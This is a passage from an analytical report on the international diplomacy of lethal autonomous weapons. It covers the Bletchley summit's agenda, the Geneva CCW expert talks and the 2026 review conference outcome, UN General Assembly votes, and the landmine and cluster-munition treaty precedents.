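The Philippines spoke openly about military AI. On 15 December 2023, six weeks after Bletchley, its foreign ministry issued a press release, cited by SIPRI, calling for Indo-Pacific voices on the risks of autonomous weapons. The Lords committee quoted a Philippine under-secretary, Carlos Sorreta, who warned that AI speeds up war when delays are "critical breathing spaces for diplomacy". The government was willing to say such things to its neighbours and to foreign legislators, so if it stayed quiet at the summit,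 it probably did so because it preferred to press the issue elsewhere.

Automated Decision Research found that 130 states had expressed support for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by September 2026. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, put the number of opponents at about a dozen (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). A coalition that large gains little by moving the issue to a summit where the host picks the guests and several of the opponents are present. Costa Rica, a treaty supporter with no seat at Bletchley, later helped limit the UN's new AI bodies to non-military matters.

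Critics can answer that guests who depend on a host's invitation rarely challenge the programme, and that governments may accept a separate weapons forum because they don't expect to win a joint one. That is possible, and it is close to Bachrach and Baratz's argument, but it makes the theory hard to test because both protest and silence would count as signs of the host's power. Endorsing the declaration doesn't prove that these states approved of everything it left out, but it does put the burden on critics to find a government that wanted to speak about weapons and felt unable to.

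### Telling intent from convenience

The omission may have spared Britain an awkward discussion without anyone having planned it that way, so the effect does not prove a motive. Some kinds of evidence would help distinguish deliberate self-protection from a wish to avoid quarrels.

| Evidence | Would suggest self-protection | Would suggest convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the Bletchley scope paper | Defence officials removed military use to protect British programmes or prevent a treaty | Military use never appeared, or diplomats removed it to keep a guest from leaving |
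| Requests from participants | The host refused one because of its own forces | Nobody asked, or the host proposed another forum and worked for a result there |
| Sessions without rivals | The host left military AI out of these too | The host raised it once rivals had gone |
| Summits with different hosts | Hosts that accept limits on weapons give the subject more room | All hosts leave it out, whatever their position on a treaty |

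Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, said before the summit that "it might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries. MR Online, an opinion site, quotes the remark and adds that Chinese delegates were mostly absent from the second day's public events. Military use was still not the main subject that day, so fear of losing China's participation cannot fully explain the omission, although Britain may also have wanted to avoid a dispute among allies.

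Comparing the French and British summits gives the critics modest support. France allowed a declaration on human control of weapons at its summit in February 2025, and by that September it was ready to negotiate an instrument. Britain was not ready by then, and its summit at Bletchley had produced no such declaration. But France also kept weapons out of its main declaration, and two summits are too few to show a pattern.

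Britain's conduct elsewhere weakens this case. It co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons in 2023 and co-hosted a REAIM summit in 2024, so it was comfortable with discussion and with principles that restate existing law. It resisted new legal obligations, but the Bletchley summit could not have created any. On this evidence, convenience and habit explain the agenda at least as well as a plan to shield British forces, though officials may have had both reasons.

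The drafts of the scope paper and the correspondence between the science and defence ministries would be much better evidence. Researchers could request them under Britain's freedom of information law, but officials can withhold papers that might harm foreign relations. Government files normally go to the National Archives after 20 years, so those on Bletchley are due in about 2043.

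## What the Geneva weapons talks achieved by November 2026

The International AI Safety Report left autonomous weapons to other forums, and British ministers named the Geneva talks as the best one. Whether that was wise depends on what those talks could deliver. When leaders met at Bletchley, the parties to the CCW had been discussing these weapons for almost ten years. By late November 2026 they had a working description of the weapons and some general principles, but had not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

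### From informal meetings to a draft text

The parties took up the subject in November 2013, when they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. They held it in May 2014, then held one more in 2015 and another in 2016. Diplomats used these meetings to learn about the technology and had no mandate to draft anything. At the Fifth Review Conference in 2016, the parties set up the GGE to build on that work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Every party may take part, so the group is closer to a full meeting of the parties than to a panel of specialists.

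In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. One, which Bruun and colleagues quote, is that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another is that the necessary degree of human involvement depends on the context, and a third is that governments should not talk about the machines as if they were people. States could accept these principles without giving up any weapons, but they could no longer blame an unlawful killing on the machine.

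Treaty supporters hoped that the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, would start negotiations, but the parties extended the discussions instead. The group met for ten days in 2022, according to the dates in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

In November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, the parties gave the GGE a more precise task: to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Elements are parts of an agreement, such as a definition or a prohibition. The group had until the end of 2026, so there was some reason to say in late 2023 that Geneva was dealing with autonomous weapons.

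The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text during the second session of 2024. He merged the states' proposals into one draft and issued a new version after delegations had argued over each passage. The draft's five parts covered the description of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures to ensure compliance, and accountability. He later said the rolling text had moved delegations away from political positioning and towards legal and technical detail.

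The group had little time for a large job. The chair said it had met formally for 30 days in three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks, reported that the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate. The two previous annual meetings each lasted three days.

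### Three disputes over the wording

The dispute over the word "lethal" ended in a partial compromise. The ICRC suggested keeping it, as China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted, and adding a clarification that a weapon still counts as lethal if it can also be used without killing anyone. According to Bruun and colleagues, the proposal received wide support in 2025, at first even from Israel and the United States.

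The chair interpreted the September 2026 description's reference to loss of life as excluding only machines that cannot kill, such as one that could only stun people. This interpretation is weaker for being a statement by the chair and not part of the description. Colombia and Ireland both said at the preparatory meeting that future work should build on the statement, presumably so that it is not forgotten.

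India, Japan and Singapore got the verb "identify" into the description. The description also excludes weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". That phrase could have become a large loophole, because a government might claim that all enemy tanks were a specific group. The chair ruled this out on the GGE's last evening, according to the United Nations transcript. The people planning the attack must have picked out the group, such as a particular formation. A munition sent against a column of tanks that an officer has found falls outside the description, while one sent to look for tanks in general falls inside it.

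The third dispute was over whether the law already requires human control. In 2025 most states accepted the chair's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which avoids setting one level of control for every weapon. A ship's missile defence on the open sea, for example, needs less supervision than a weapon searching a town. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that existing law implicitly requires such control. The United States argued that control and judgement are useful ways of complying with the law, but that no existing rule requires them.

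Suppose an army launches a weapon that nobody can supervise or restrain, and it happens to hit only lawful targets. The army may still have broken the law on the Austrian view, but probably has not on the American one. India and Israel also worried that the phrase might require control during design and deployment as well as use.

Each side's legal position is in tension with its position on a treaty. If the law already requires human control, a treaty would mostly spell out an existing duty, and Austria has to explain why that needs years of negotiation. Austria answers that governments interpret the present law differently, and in September 2026 it warned of a "myriad of national approaches". If the law does not require human control, the American claim that existing law is enough is harder to defend, because almost every government says that people must stay in control.

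The group did not settle the question. Delegates from Brazil, Norway and the United States said the report recognises that "control and human judgment" are needed to comply with the law. In the chair's earlier wording, "human" described both control and judgment, but read literally it now describes only judgment. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye recorded its understanding that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not demand constant direct control at every phase. A government could therefore accept the report and still deny any duty to supervise a particular weapon.

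### The case for leaving the law as it is

The resisting governments point out that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. If an army cannot use an autonomous weapon without hitting civilians indiscriminately, it may not use that weapon, even if no treaty names it. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own methods of human control. India feared "parallel" sets of rules. This is a serious concern, because armies fighting side by side could have different obligations if only some states accept a special law for autonomous weapons.

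They also argue that autonomy could save lives. The United States gave its reasons in *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2018 working paper for the GGE. Munitions could disable themselves instead of lying unexploded in a field. Software could alert commanders to civilians they had missed and help weapons hit the intended target. A machine under attack also has less need to shoot back immediately, because no crew will die if it waits. In September 2026, Russia similarly said the weapons could significantly reduce the harmful effects of attacks.

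Definitions were the third problem. The American delegate said that the group had long been unable to agree on a description, partly because the technology kept changing and partly because a bad description would cover too much or too little. India warned against stigmatising a technology that also has peaceful uses. A treaty is difficult to amend, so a mistake in its definition could last for decades.

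The last argument against a treaty is that rivals might not join it, or might cheat and gain an advantage in battle. Singapore, which is not a leading opponent, put the case most fairly at the meeting. It called a binding instrument the "gold standard", but said that one would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use the weapons stayed outside it. British ministers had gone further in 2024 and called a treaty a gift to adversaries.

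The argument from definitions became much weaker on 4 September, when the same governments accepted a working description, though Sari's objection about networked systems suggests that the description still needs work. The argument from rivals is strong against a ban on weapons that armies find useful, but much weaker against a duty to test weapons properly, since an army gains nothing by fielding a weapon that behaves unpredictably.

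The group removed a rule requiring weapons to be reliable. Governments that argue autonomous weapons make fewer errors should have welcomed that rule, because their argument depends on evidence that a weapon is reliable.

In September, American diplomats asked for more time, including a mandate of several years and more sessions, as well as expert subgroups. Some of their reasons were technical, such as the unresolved question of when a government should repeat the legal review of a weapon it has modified. France, which was open to negotiations, also listed this question as unresolved. Such questions do need answers, but states disagree about whether to answer them before or during negotiations. Norway wanted to address them during negotiations through extra meetings of specialists, as the parties had done for an earlier protocol on unexploded munitions.

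The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that, according to an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon aims to have the command operating by 1 October 2027, before the latest Geneva deadline. Officers will be choosing weapons and writing procedures while diplomats are still discussing limits, and governments rarely like to give up what their forces have already adopted. The new command does not show that the United States plans to use weapons unlawfully, and many military drones have human pilots.

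### What the experts removed in the final week

In March 2026 the chair of the talks told Reuters that progress was urgent (Le Poidevin, 2026). By the summer the draft report looked fairly strong. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called it a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations, which that year's review conference could launch. The ICRC praised the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and its requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

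The ICRC also found two large gaps. The draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, as the December 2025 version had. The ICRC explained the second gap with the example of a civilian bus. Unlike a warship, a bus can become a lawful target when soldiers use it for a day and lose that status when they return it to its owner. A weapon launched while the soldiers were aboard could strike when the passengers are civilians again.

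The final session ran from 31 August to 4 September. On the last evening the chair "stopped the clock", which diplomats do to let a meeting continue past its deadline. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, before anyone had published the text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The table compares the drafts with the result as delegates described it the following week.

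| Subject | Drafts before the final session | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Working description of the weapons | Present | Present |
| Ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit | Present | Absent, according to Brazil and the ICRC |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Present | Absent |
| Measures for human control | Detailed | Some basic measures |
| Legal review after a weapon is modified | Present | Absent |
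| Ethical considerations | Present | Absent |
| Only targets that are military by nature | Present in December 2025, absent by July 2026 | Absent |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Absent from the July 2026 draft | Absent |
| Human responsibility and accountability | Present | Present, though weaker than Mexico wanted |

Brazil slightly overstated the case when it said that every earlier version had contained the language on predictability. Reaching Critical Will noted that participants at informal consultations in January had complained that some of it was missing. The missing language had returned by July, so the experts knew how much many states wanted it when they removed it.

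The most worrying change is the loss of the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects. Brazil and the ICRC regard that ban as part of existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The report is therefore narrower than what many of the states that wrote it think the law already requires. Panama told the meeting that nobody could read the elements as weakening existing obligations, while the United States spoke of "tremendous accomplishments".

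Austria blamed late changes on "a few delegations" it did not name. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Automated Decision Research found that by the last morning only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten or more times in the formal sessions. That is consistent with her accusation but does not prove it, and the meetings that mattered most were probably informal.

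### Support grew while the text shrank

The number of states ready to negotiate rose throughout this period. Forty-two had signed the joint statement of September 2025, and 47 supported an updated one in September 2026. The African Group made its own statement calling the draft a sufficient foundation. Automated Decision Research counted 76 states across all such statements, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority.

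These states wanted to negotiate "an instrument", and they had endorsed versions of the text from before the September cuts. A separate count of states supporting a legally binding instrument had reached 98 by the middle of the review conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The campaign has an interest in a high number, but independent reports from the conference also described a large majority.

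At the preparatory meeting, supporters insisted that they would not accept more of the same. Ireland said that another extension of the discussions would "run counter to the needs of the moment". Panama suggested that five days of meetings would be enough if the parties only wanted to repeat themselves. The ICRC's delegate said in about a dozen different ways that the old mandate was finished. Others were more careful. China wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, and Britain wanted one with "broad support".

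Governments then put forward very different plans.

| Plan | Deadline | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 2027, after 25 days of talks | Draft protocol |
| Peru's ambassador, as chair of the responsible committee | 2028, after 15 days of talks in each year | Draft protocol |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding agreement |
| Adopted on 21 November 2026 | 2028 | An instrument whose legal force is undecided |

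The seven countries planned three sessions in 2027. On 22 October a wider group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Britain did not join them. The Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, released his draft the next day. According to Løvold, the plan gave the objectors an extra year but kept the aim of a protocol, and only about a dozen states held out for the faster timetable during the conference.

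*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), a report by The Science Diplomat, describes the American plan for five more years of talks. That would have extended the talks to about 2031, by which time they would have lasted 18 years without producing a binding rule. The plan was consistent with what American diplomats had asked for in September.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

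The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the rest of the conference. It needs some caution because Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and because the last sessions were closed. The main outcome it reports matches the Associated Press report published by ABC News.

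By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the main parts of Peru's draft in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" appeared beside "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" beside "protocol". On Friday afternoon, a new version proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Few people seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached.

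Supporters kept making concessions during the night, moving from a framework protocol to a protocol, then to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and finally to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text was a request for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with no remaining commitment to anything binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By half past three both expressions had been removed from the text.

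The conference ended just before five on Saturday morning, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The parties agreed to use consensus to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

Most reports, including *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), hold Russia responsible for the final wording. Løvold blames the United States equally in his headline, but the specific objections he records from the last hours are Russian. A treaty mandate might still have failed if Russia had agreed, because the United States had proposed a non-binding result and could have blocked anything else. It did not need to do so while Russia was objecting.

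The GGE's mandate had ended, and because the parties decide by consensus, any one of them could have stopped the talks by blocking a new mandate. Governments that wanted new rules would then have lost their place in the only forum that includes the main producers and has the power to adopt a protocol, while governments content with existing law would have lost little. Supporters of new rules therefore made most of the concessions, even though they were the majority.

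Russia also stood to lose if the talks collapsed completely. It had said in September that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive, and a collapse would have encouraged states seeking rules to go to the General Assembly or write a treaty on their own. This may be why Russia accepted a deadline and the word "instrument" at all.

The parties have agreed on new weapons law under the consensus rule before. They banned blinding lasers in 1995 and adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. The Guardian's claim of 30 years without new weapons law leaves out the 2003 protocol. Those agreements were possible because no powerful state thought it had much to lose. Several powerful states see autonomous weapons as central to how they will fight, and the consensus rule gives each of them a veto.

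### Progress or delay

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and then asked whether the glass was half full or half empty. There is a reasonable case for half full. From 2024 to 2026 the experts could only formulate elements of an instrument. Now the parties have told them to produce the instrument itself by a set date, and have not ruled out a binding one. The deadline matches the one in Peru's draft and is about three years earlier than the American plan would have allowed. Every major military power is still taking part, and the experts start with a working description that the group had failed to agree on since 2017. Germany's delegate said in September that such substantive agreements are now rare in Geneva.

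Critics see the outcome as two more years of talk. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that states were "pushing the can down the road". "Elaborating" a text can mean much the same as "formulating" one. The parties must still decide by consensus whether the experts' text will bind anyone, which they could not agree on in November. The talks will start from a report that lost its rules on predictability, under a mandate that no longer mentions prohibitions. António Guterres, who had wanted a binding deal in 2026, leaves office at the end of the year without one.

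The second reading is better supported. The talks made progress between 2024 and the summer of 2026, when most parties thought they had a text worth negotiating on. Since then, the objectors have weakened the content and removed the commitment to negotiate, while giving up little in return. A government that opposed binding rules before the conference can keep opposing them until 2028 without breaking a promise.

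The best reason to doubt that the AI summits could safely leave autonomous weapons to Geneva is that the experts there had no way to overcome a refusal by Russia or the United States. The experts were competent, and no two-day summit could have matched their careful work on questions such as what counts as a "specific group of targets". A leaders' summit could not have overcome a refusal either, but leaders can at least give a delegation the instructions it says it lacks.

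The first sign of whether the new mandate improves on the old one should come in 2027. If the draft again requires weapons to be predictable and reliable, and the United States and Russia don't block that wording, the November compromise will look better than it does now. If the parties spend the year arguing about what "elaborate" means, supporters of new rules will have a strong reason to negotiate in another forum.

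## What the General Assembly votes show and what a majority can do

Russia and the United States kept the majority of states at a Geneva conference from getting a treaty mandate. The General Assembly is the obvious place for treaty supporters to go next, because no state has a veto there. Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons there every year since 2023, and no more than six states have ever voted against one. The votes do not simply divide weak states from strong ones, since several strong states vote with the majority and some very weak ones do not.

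### Four years of votes

States vote on each text twice, first in the First Committee in the autumn and then in the full Assembly, usually in December. The table shows how many states voted for, voted against and abstained. The state names come from the later vote each year.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
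| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Ukraine |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | No reported vote by 5 December | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Nine states, which Løvold does not name |

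A United Nations roll call lists the states for 2024, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists those for 2025.

The number of votes in favour varies mostly with attendance. Human Rights Watch (2024) recorded 164 in the First Committee in 2023, but 152 in the full Assembly on 22 December, when ten fewer states took part. In 2024 the total rose between the committee vote and the Assembly vote, with Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada adding their support, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

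Comparing the committee votes with one another is fairer. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported 156 votes in favour that year, and Løvold reported 163 in October 2026, but eight more states voted in 2026. Among states that voted or abstained, the share in favour was between 91% and 93% in all four years.

Over the same period Austria and its partners have asked for more. In 2023 the Assembly requested a report from the secretary-general. In 2024 it arranged two days of consultations, and in 2025 it urged the CCW's parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 committee text calls on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Keeping the same share of the vote for a stronger request is progress, though the United States and Israel came to oppose the resolutions.

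### What a yes vote commits a state to

A state that votes yes takes on no legal obligation and does not have to favour a treaty. In the 2025 text, the Assembly only notes that Guterres has called for a legally binding instrument. The Assembly itself asks for "elements for an instrument", which could turn out to be guidelines. It also recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. The text's firmest statement is that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which every government already accepts.

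A yes vote did not necessarily mean support for negotiating a treaty. In the official record of the UN General Assembly (2023), the American delegate was "pleased to support" the resolution but said a few sentences later that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument. The delegate preferred draft articles to clarify existing law, which the United States had submitted in Geneva with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain. All seven countries except Poland voted yes the following year.

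The number of states that want a binding instrument is a closer measure of support for a treaty than the General Assembly vote. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in November 2026, and Automated Decision Research's longer list had 130. Even if the longer list is right, at least 33 of the 163 states that voted yes in October had not asked for a binding treaty.

A vote can also understate a state's support for rules. Fiji told the United Nations in 2024 that it wanted a binding treaty and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but it abstained in the General Assembly vote that December.

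### Testing the North–South reading

The votes partly fit a conflict between strong and weak states, in which the strong would vote no and the weak would vote yes. The United States, China and Russia, which have the world's three largest military budgets, did not support the 2025 resolution. Human Rights Watch noted that China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, all of which withheld their support in 2023, had been investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

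Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea voted yes in 2024, and all have large defence budgets and advanced arms industries. Austria, the leading sponsor, is a rich European country. The United Nations lists 21 sponsors on the 2025 draft, and eight are European, including Switzerland, Belgium and Ireland. The others range from Brazil and Mexico to Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Kiribati. None of the sponsors is among the leading developers of these weapons, so the strong states in the majority have voted for the text but have not sponsored it.

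Some weak states also vote no or abstain, and diplomatic ties seem to explain these votes better than military strength does. Burundi, one of the poorest countries in the world, voted no in 2025 after voting yes the year before. It has no obvious arsenal to protect, and the vote was probably not a mistake, because it opposed two other resolutions on military uses of AI the same day. Nicaragua has abstained twice. Mali voted no in 2023, when its military government depended on Russia for arms and fighters.

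Iran gave different reasons for abstaining in 2023. Its delegate said that the draft did not define the weapons clearly and that human rights did not belong in it. He also objected to a reference to an event that had excluded some states. Iran may have had other reasons, given its own drone industry.

The 2024 abstentions fit the North–South reading especially poorly. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained. They are near Russia and weaker than it, and they may well think that cheap autonomous weapons would help them more than a treaty that Russia opposes. Pakistan, by contrast, is weaker than India but wants binding limits. A weak state's position therefore depends on whether it expects these weapons to help it or its stronger neighbour.

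By 2025 Poland was the only one of those six still abstaining. According to Bruun and colleagues, Poland and Türkiye both co-sponsored that year's resolution on military AI in general. Both governments accepted UN discussion of military AI and withheld support only on autonomous weapons.

Other votes divide rich and poor countries much more sharply than those on autonomous weapons. The 2025 resolution on human control of nuclear command systems, which Britain and France opposed, received only 118 votes, with 44 abstentions. The November 2026 committee vote on the UN's role in civilian AI, which EconoTimes reported, was much closer. Most of Europe votes with Africa and Latin America on autonomous weapons, so it would be odd to call them the main North–South dispute over AI.

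The divide is easier to see among the states that vote yes. The governments that prefer to clarify existing law are mostly wealthy American allies, while states in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa issued most of the regional communiqués demanding a binding treaty. But Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, which are also wealthy, wanted a draft protocol as early as 2027. Voters in rich countries also seem to favour a treaty. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons, and Løvold reports similarly strong support in France and Germany.

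A small group of states expects to gain from autonomous weapons, and some of their partners vote with them. The group includes the countries whose consent would matter most.

### India, Argentina and the United States change position

India voted against the resolution in 2023 and abstained in 2024. In 2025 it was not listed as an opponent or an abstainer, so it either voted yes or did not vote. It was not among the five opponents in October 2026 either, but its objections in Geneva to parallel sets of rules suggest that it still does not support a treaty.

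India took much the same position on landmines. In 2023 its delegate told the First Committee that India supported a world free of anti-personnel mines but would abstain on the resolution promoting the treaty that bans them. The delegate preferred the CCW's protocol on mines because it takes account of the defence needs of countries with long borders.

Argentina has moved the other way. It sponsored Draft Protocol VI in 2022 and 2023, and it still voted yes in December 2024, a year after Javier Milei became president. But in September 2025 it was not among the 42 states ready to negotiate, which included 12 of the protocol's 14 sponsors, and that December it abstained.

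Argentina's 2025 abstention on autonomous weapons looks like part of its alignment with Washington rather than a decision about its own forces. Milei had been in office for almost a year when Argentina voted yes in 2024, so his election cannot be the whole explanation. A new US administration took office between the two votes, and Milei has aligned Argentina closely with it. On the day of the abstention, Argentina, the United States and Israel were the only states to vote against a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East.

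The most important change was by the United States, which voted yes in 2023 and 2024, then no in 2025 and 2026. It opposed treaty negotiations even while voting yes, and in 2023 its delegate rejected any "parallel process" outside the CCW. Yet it supported the 2024 text, in which the Assembly set up consultations in New York. The 2025 text was milder in that respect, since the Assembly encouraged further exchanges without arranging any.

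The United States may have opposed the resolution because of the words "future negotiations". But Bruun and colleagues also point to the change of administration and greater geopolitical tension, and the other votes that day support that explanation. The United States had voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed the 2025 one as a step towards global governance, according to Arms Control Today. It also voted with Israel against a text on preventing an arms race in outer space, which 177 states supported. These votes suggest that the administration distrusts new international processes in general and would probably have opposed even a weaker text on autonomous weapons.

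If the new American vote reflected a careful judgement about drones, supporters might win back American support by improving the draft. But if it reflected distrust of the UN, they would do better to plan for a treaty without the United States, at least until its government changes.

### Negotiating under the General Assembly

The Assembly can open treaty talks itself by passing a resolution that sets the dates, place and rules of a conference open to every member. If the rules allowed voting, no single state could block the text. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for important questions such as recommendations on peace and security, and Austria's resolutions have easily won that majority.

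Members have already taken a small step in this direction by mandating consultations in New York in 2024. Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, presents the consultations as a way to advance slow-moving negotiations, and Human Rights Watch (2024) called them a new forum. Ninety-six states attended in May 2025 and discussed subjects that the Geneva talks mostly leave out, such as police use of the weapons and their spread to armed groups. Most still wanted the CCW to remain the main forum, according to Bruun and colleagues.

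The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for exporting conventional weapons, is a useful precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. More than 110 states have joined. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so a major power can later join a treaty that it did not support at first.

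Other states, including Russia and the United States, remain outside the Arms Trade Treaty. In 2023 Cuba still complained that states had adopted it through a "premature vote" and called it unbalanced in favour of arms exporters. India also abstains in votes on the treaty but told the First Committee that its own export controls meet the treaty's objectives. If so, the treaty has some influence on a country that never joined.

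The ban on nuclear weapons is a less encouraging precedent. The Assembly voted in 2016 to open negotiations, and states adopted the treaty less than a year later, in July 2017. By October 2025 it had 74 parties. None of them has nuclear weapons, so the treaty has not eliminated any warheads. In 2025, 45 members voted against an Assembly resolution supporting the treaty.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably do better than that, because France, Germany and Sweden make advanced arms and have said they are ready to negotiate. But they offered to negotiate in the CCW, and Britain and Russia want to keep the subject there. A resolution that opened talks in New York would therefore get fewer than 163 votes. It could still pass comfortably, since more than 90 states want a binding instrument and some others would abstain.

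The stronger objection is that many governments will not want to open a rival process before 2028, the deadline the CCW's parties set themselves in November to "elaborate" an instrument. Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW. The parties did not adopt one, but they agreed on just enough that taking the issue elsewhere now would look impatient.

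Even if states wait until 2028, the Assembly could mandate more consultations in 2027 or ask the secretary-general to prepare options for a conference if the Geneva talks fail. Either step would show Russia that blocking a text in Geneva might move the negotiations to a forum where it has no veto. Russia has said it wants to avoid that, which gives the majority some leverage.

### A separate treaty, as with landmines and cluster munitions

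Governments can write a treaty without the UN's permission. Any government can invite others to a conference, usually asking participants to accept the treaty's basic aim. The participants choose their own rules, and the treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it. States that reject the aim can stay away, but they cannot block the treaty.

Canada led states to a landmine ban outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 states signed it in December 1997.

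A group of states banned cluster munitions in a similar way. These weapons scatter small bomblets, many of which fail to explode and later kill people who find them. In November 2006, the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway invited willing states to Oslo the next February, and they signed a convention there in December 2008.

The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither the mine ban treaty nor the cluster munition convention, but both treaties still achieved a good deal. Parties to the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in the weapon has almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. Parties to the cluster munition convention have destroyed all the stocks they declared. Britain had wanted to keep some cluster munitions but agreed to give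 them up during the final negotiations in 2008, so an outside process can change the position of a reluctant military power.

The treaties also affected some countries that stayed out. India told the First Committee that it observes a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines and regularly attends the mine-ban treaty's meetings as an observer. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. Cuba, by contrast, said it could not give up mines while American hostility continued.

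In 2011 the United States and other producers of cluster munitions proposed a CCW protocol that was weaker than the existing treaty banning the weapons. About 50 states that had the stronger treaty refused the protocol because it would have allowed what that treaty banned. The CCW decides by consensus, so they were able to block it. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have no existing treaty of their own, so they had to make most of the concessions in Geneva.

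The war in Ukraine has exposed the limits of both treaties. Russia has used mines and cluster munitions on a large scale, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved a supply of anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine ban. Four of the five had abstained in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons. In December 2025, 159 states supported a resolution promoting the mine ban and only Russia opposed it, but states near Russia had evidently decided that they needed mines more than the ban.

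Autonomous weapons are also a harder case than landmines. Armies expect far more from them than from mines, which many officers thought had limited military value by the 1990s. Photographs of injured children made the harm from mines obvious, while someone who survives a drone attack may have no way of knowing whether a person or a program chose the target. It is also harder to prove that a state has given up autonomous weapons, because software can't be blown up in front of observers as mines can.

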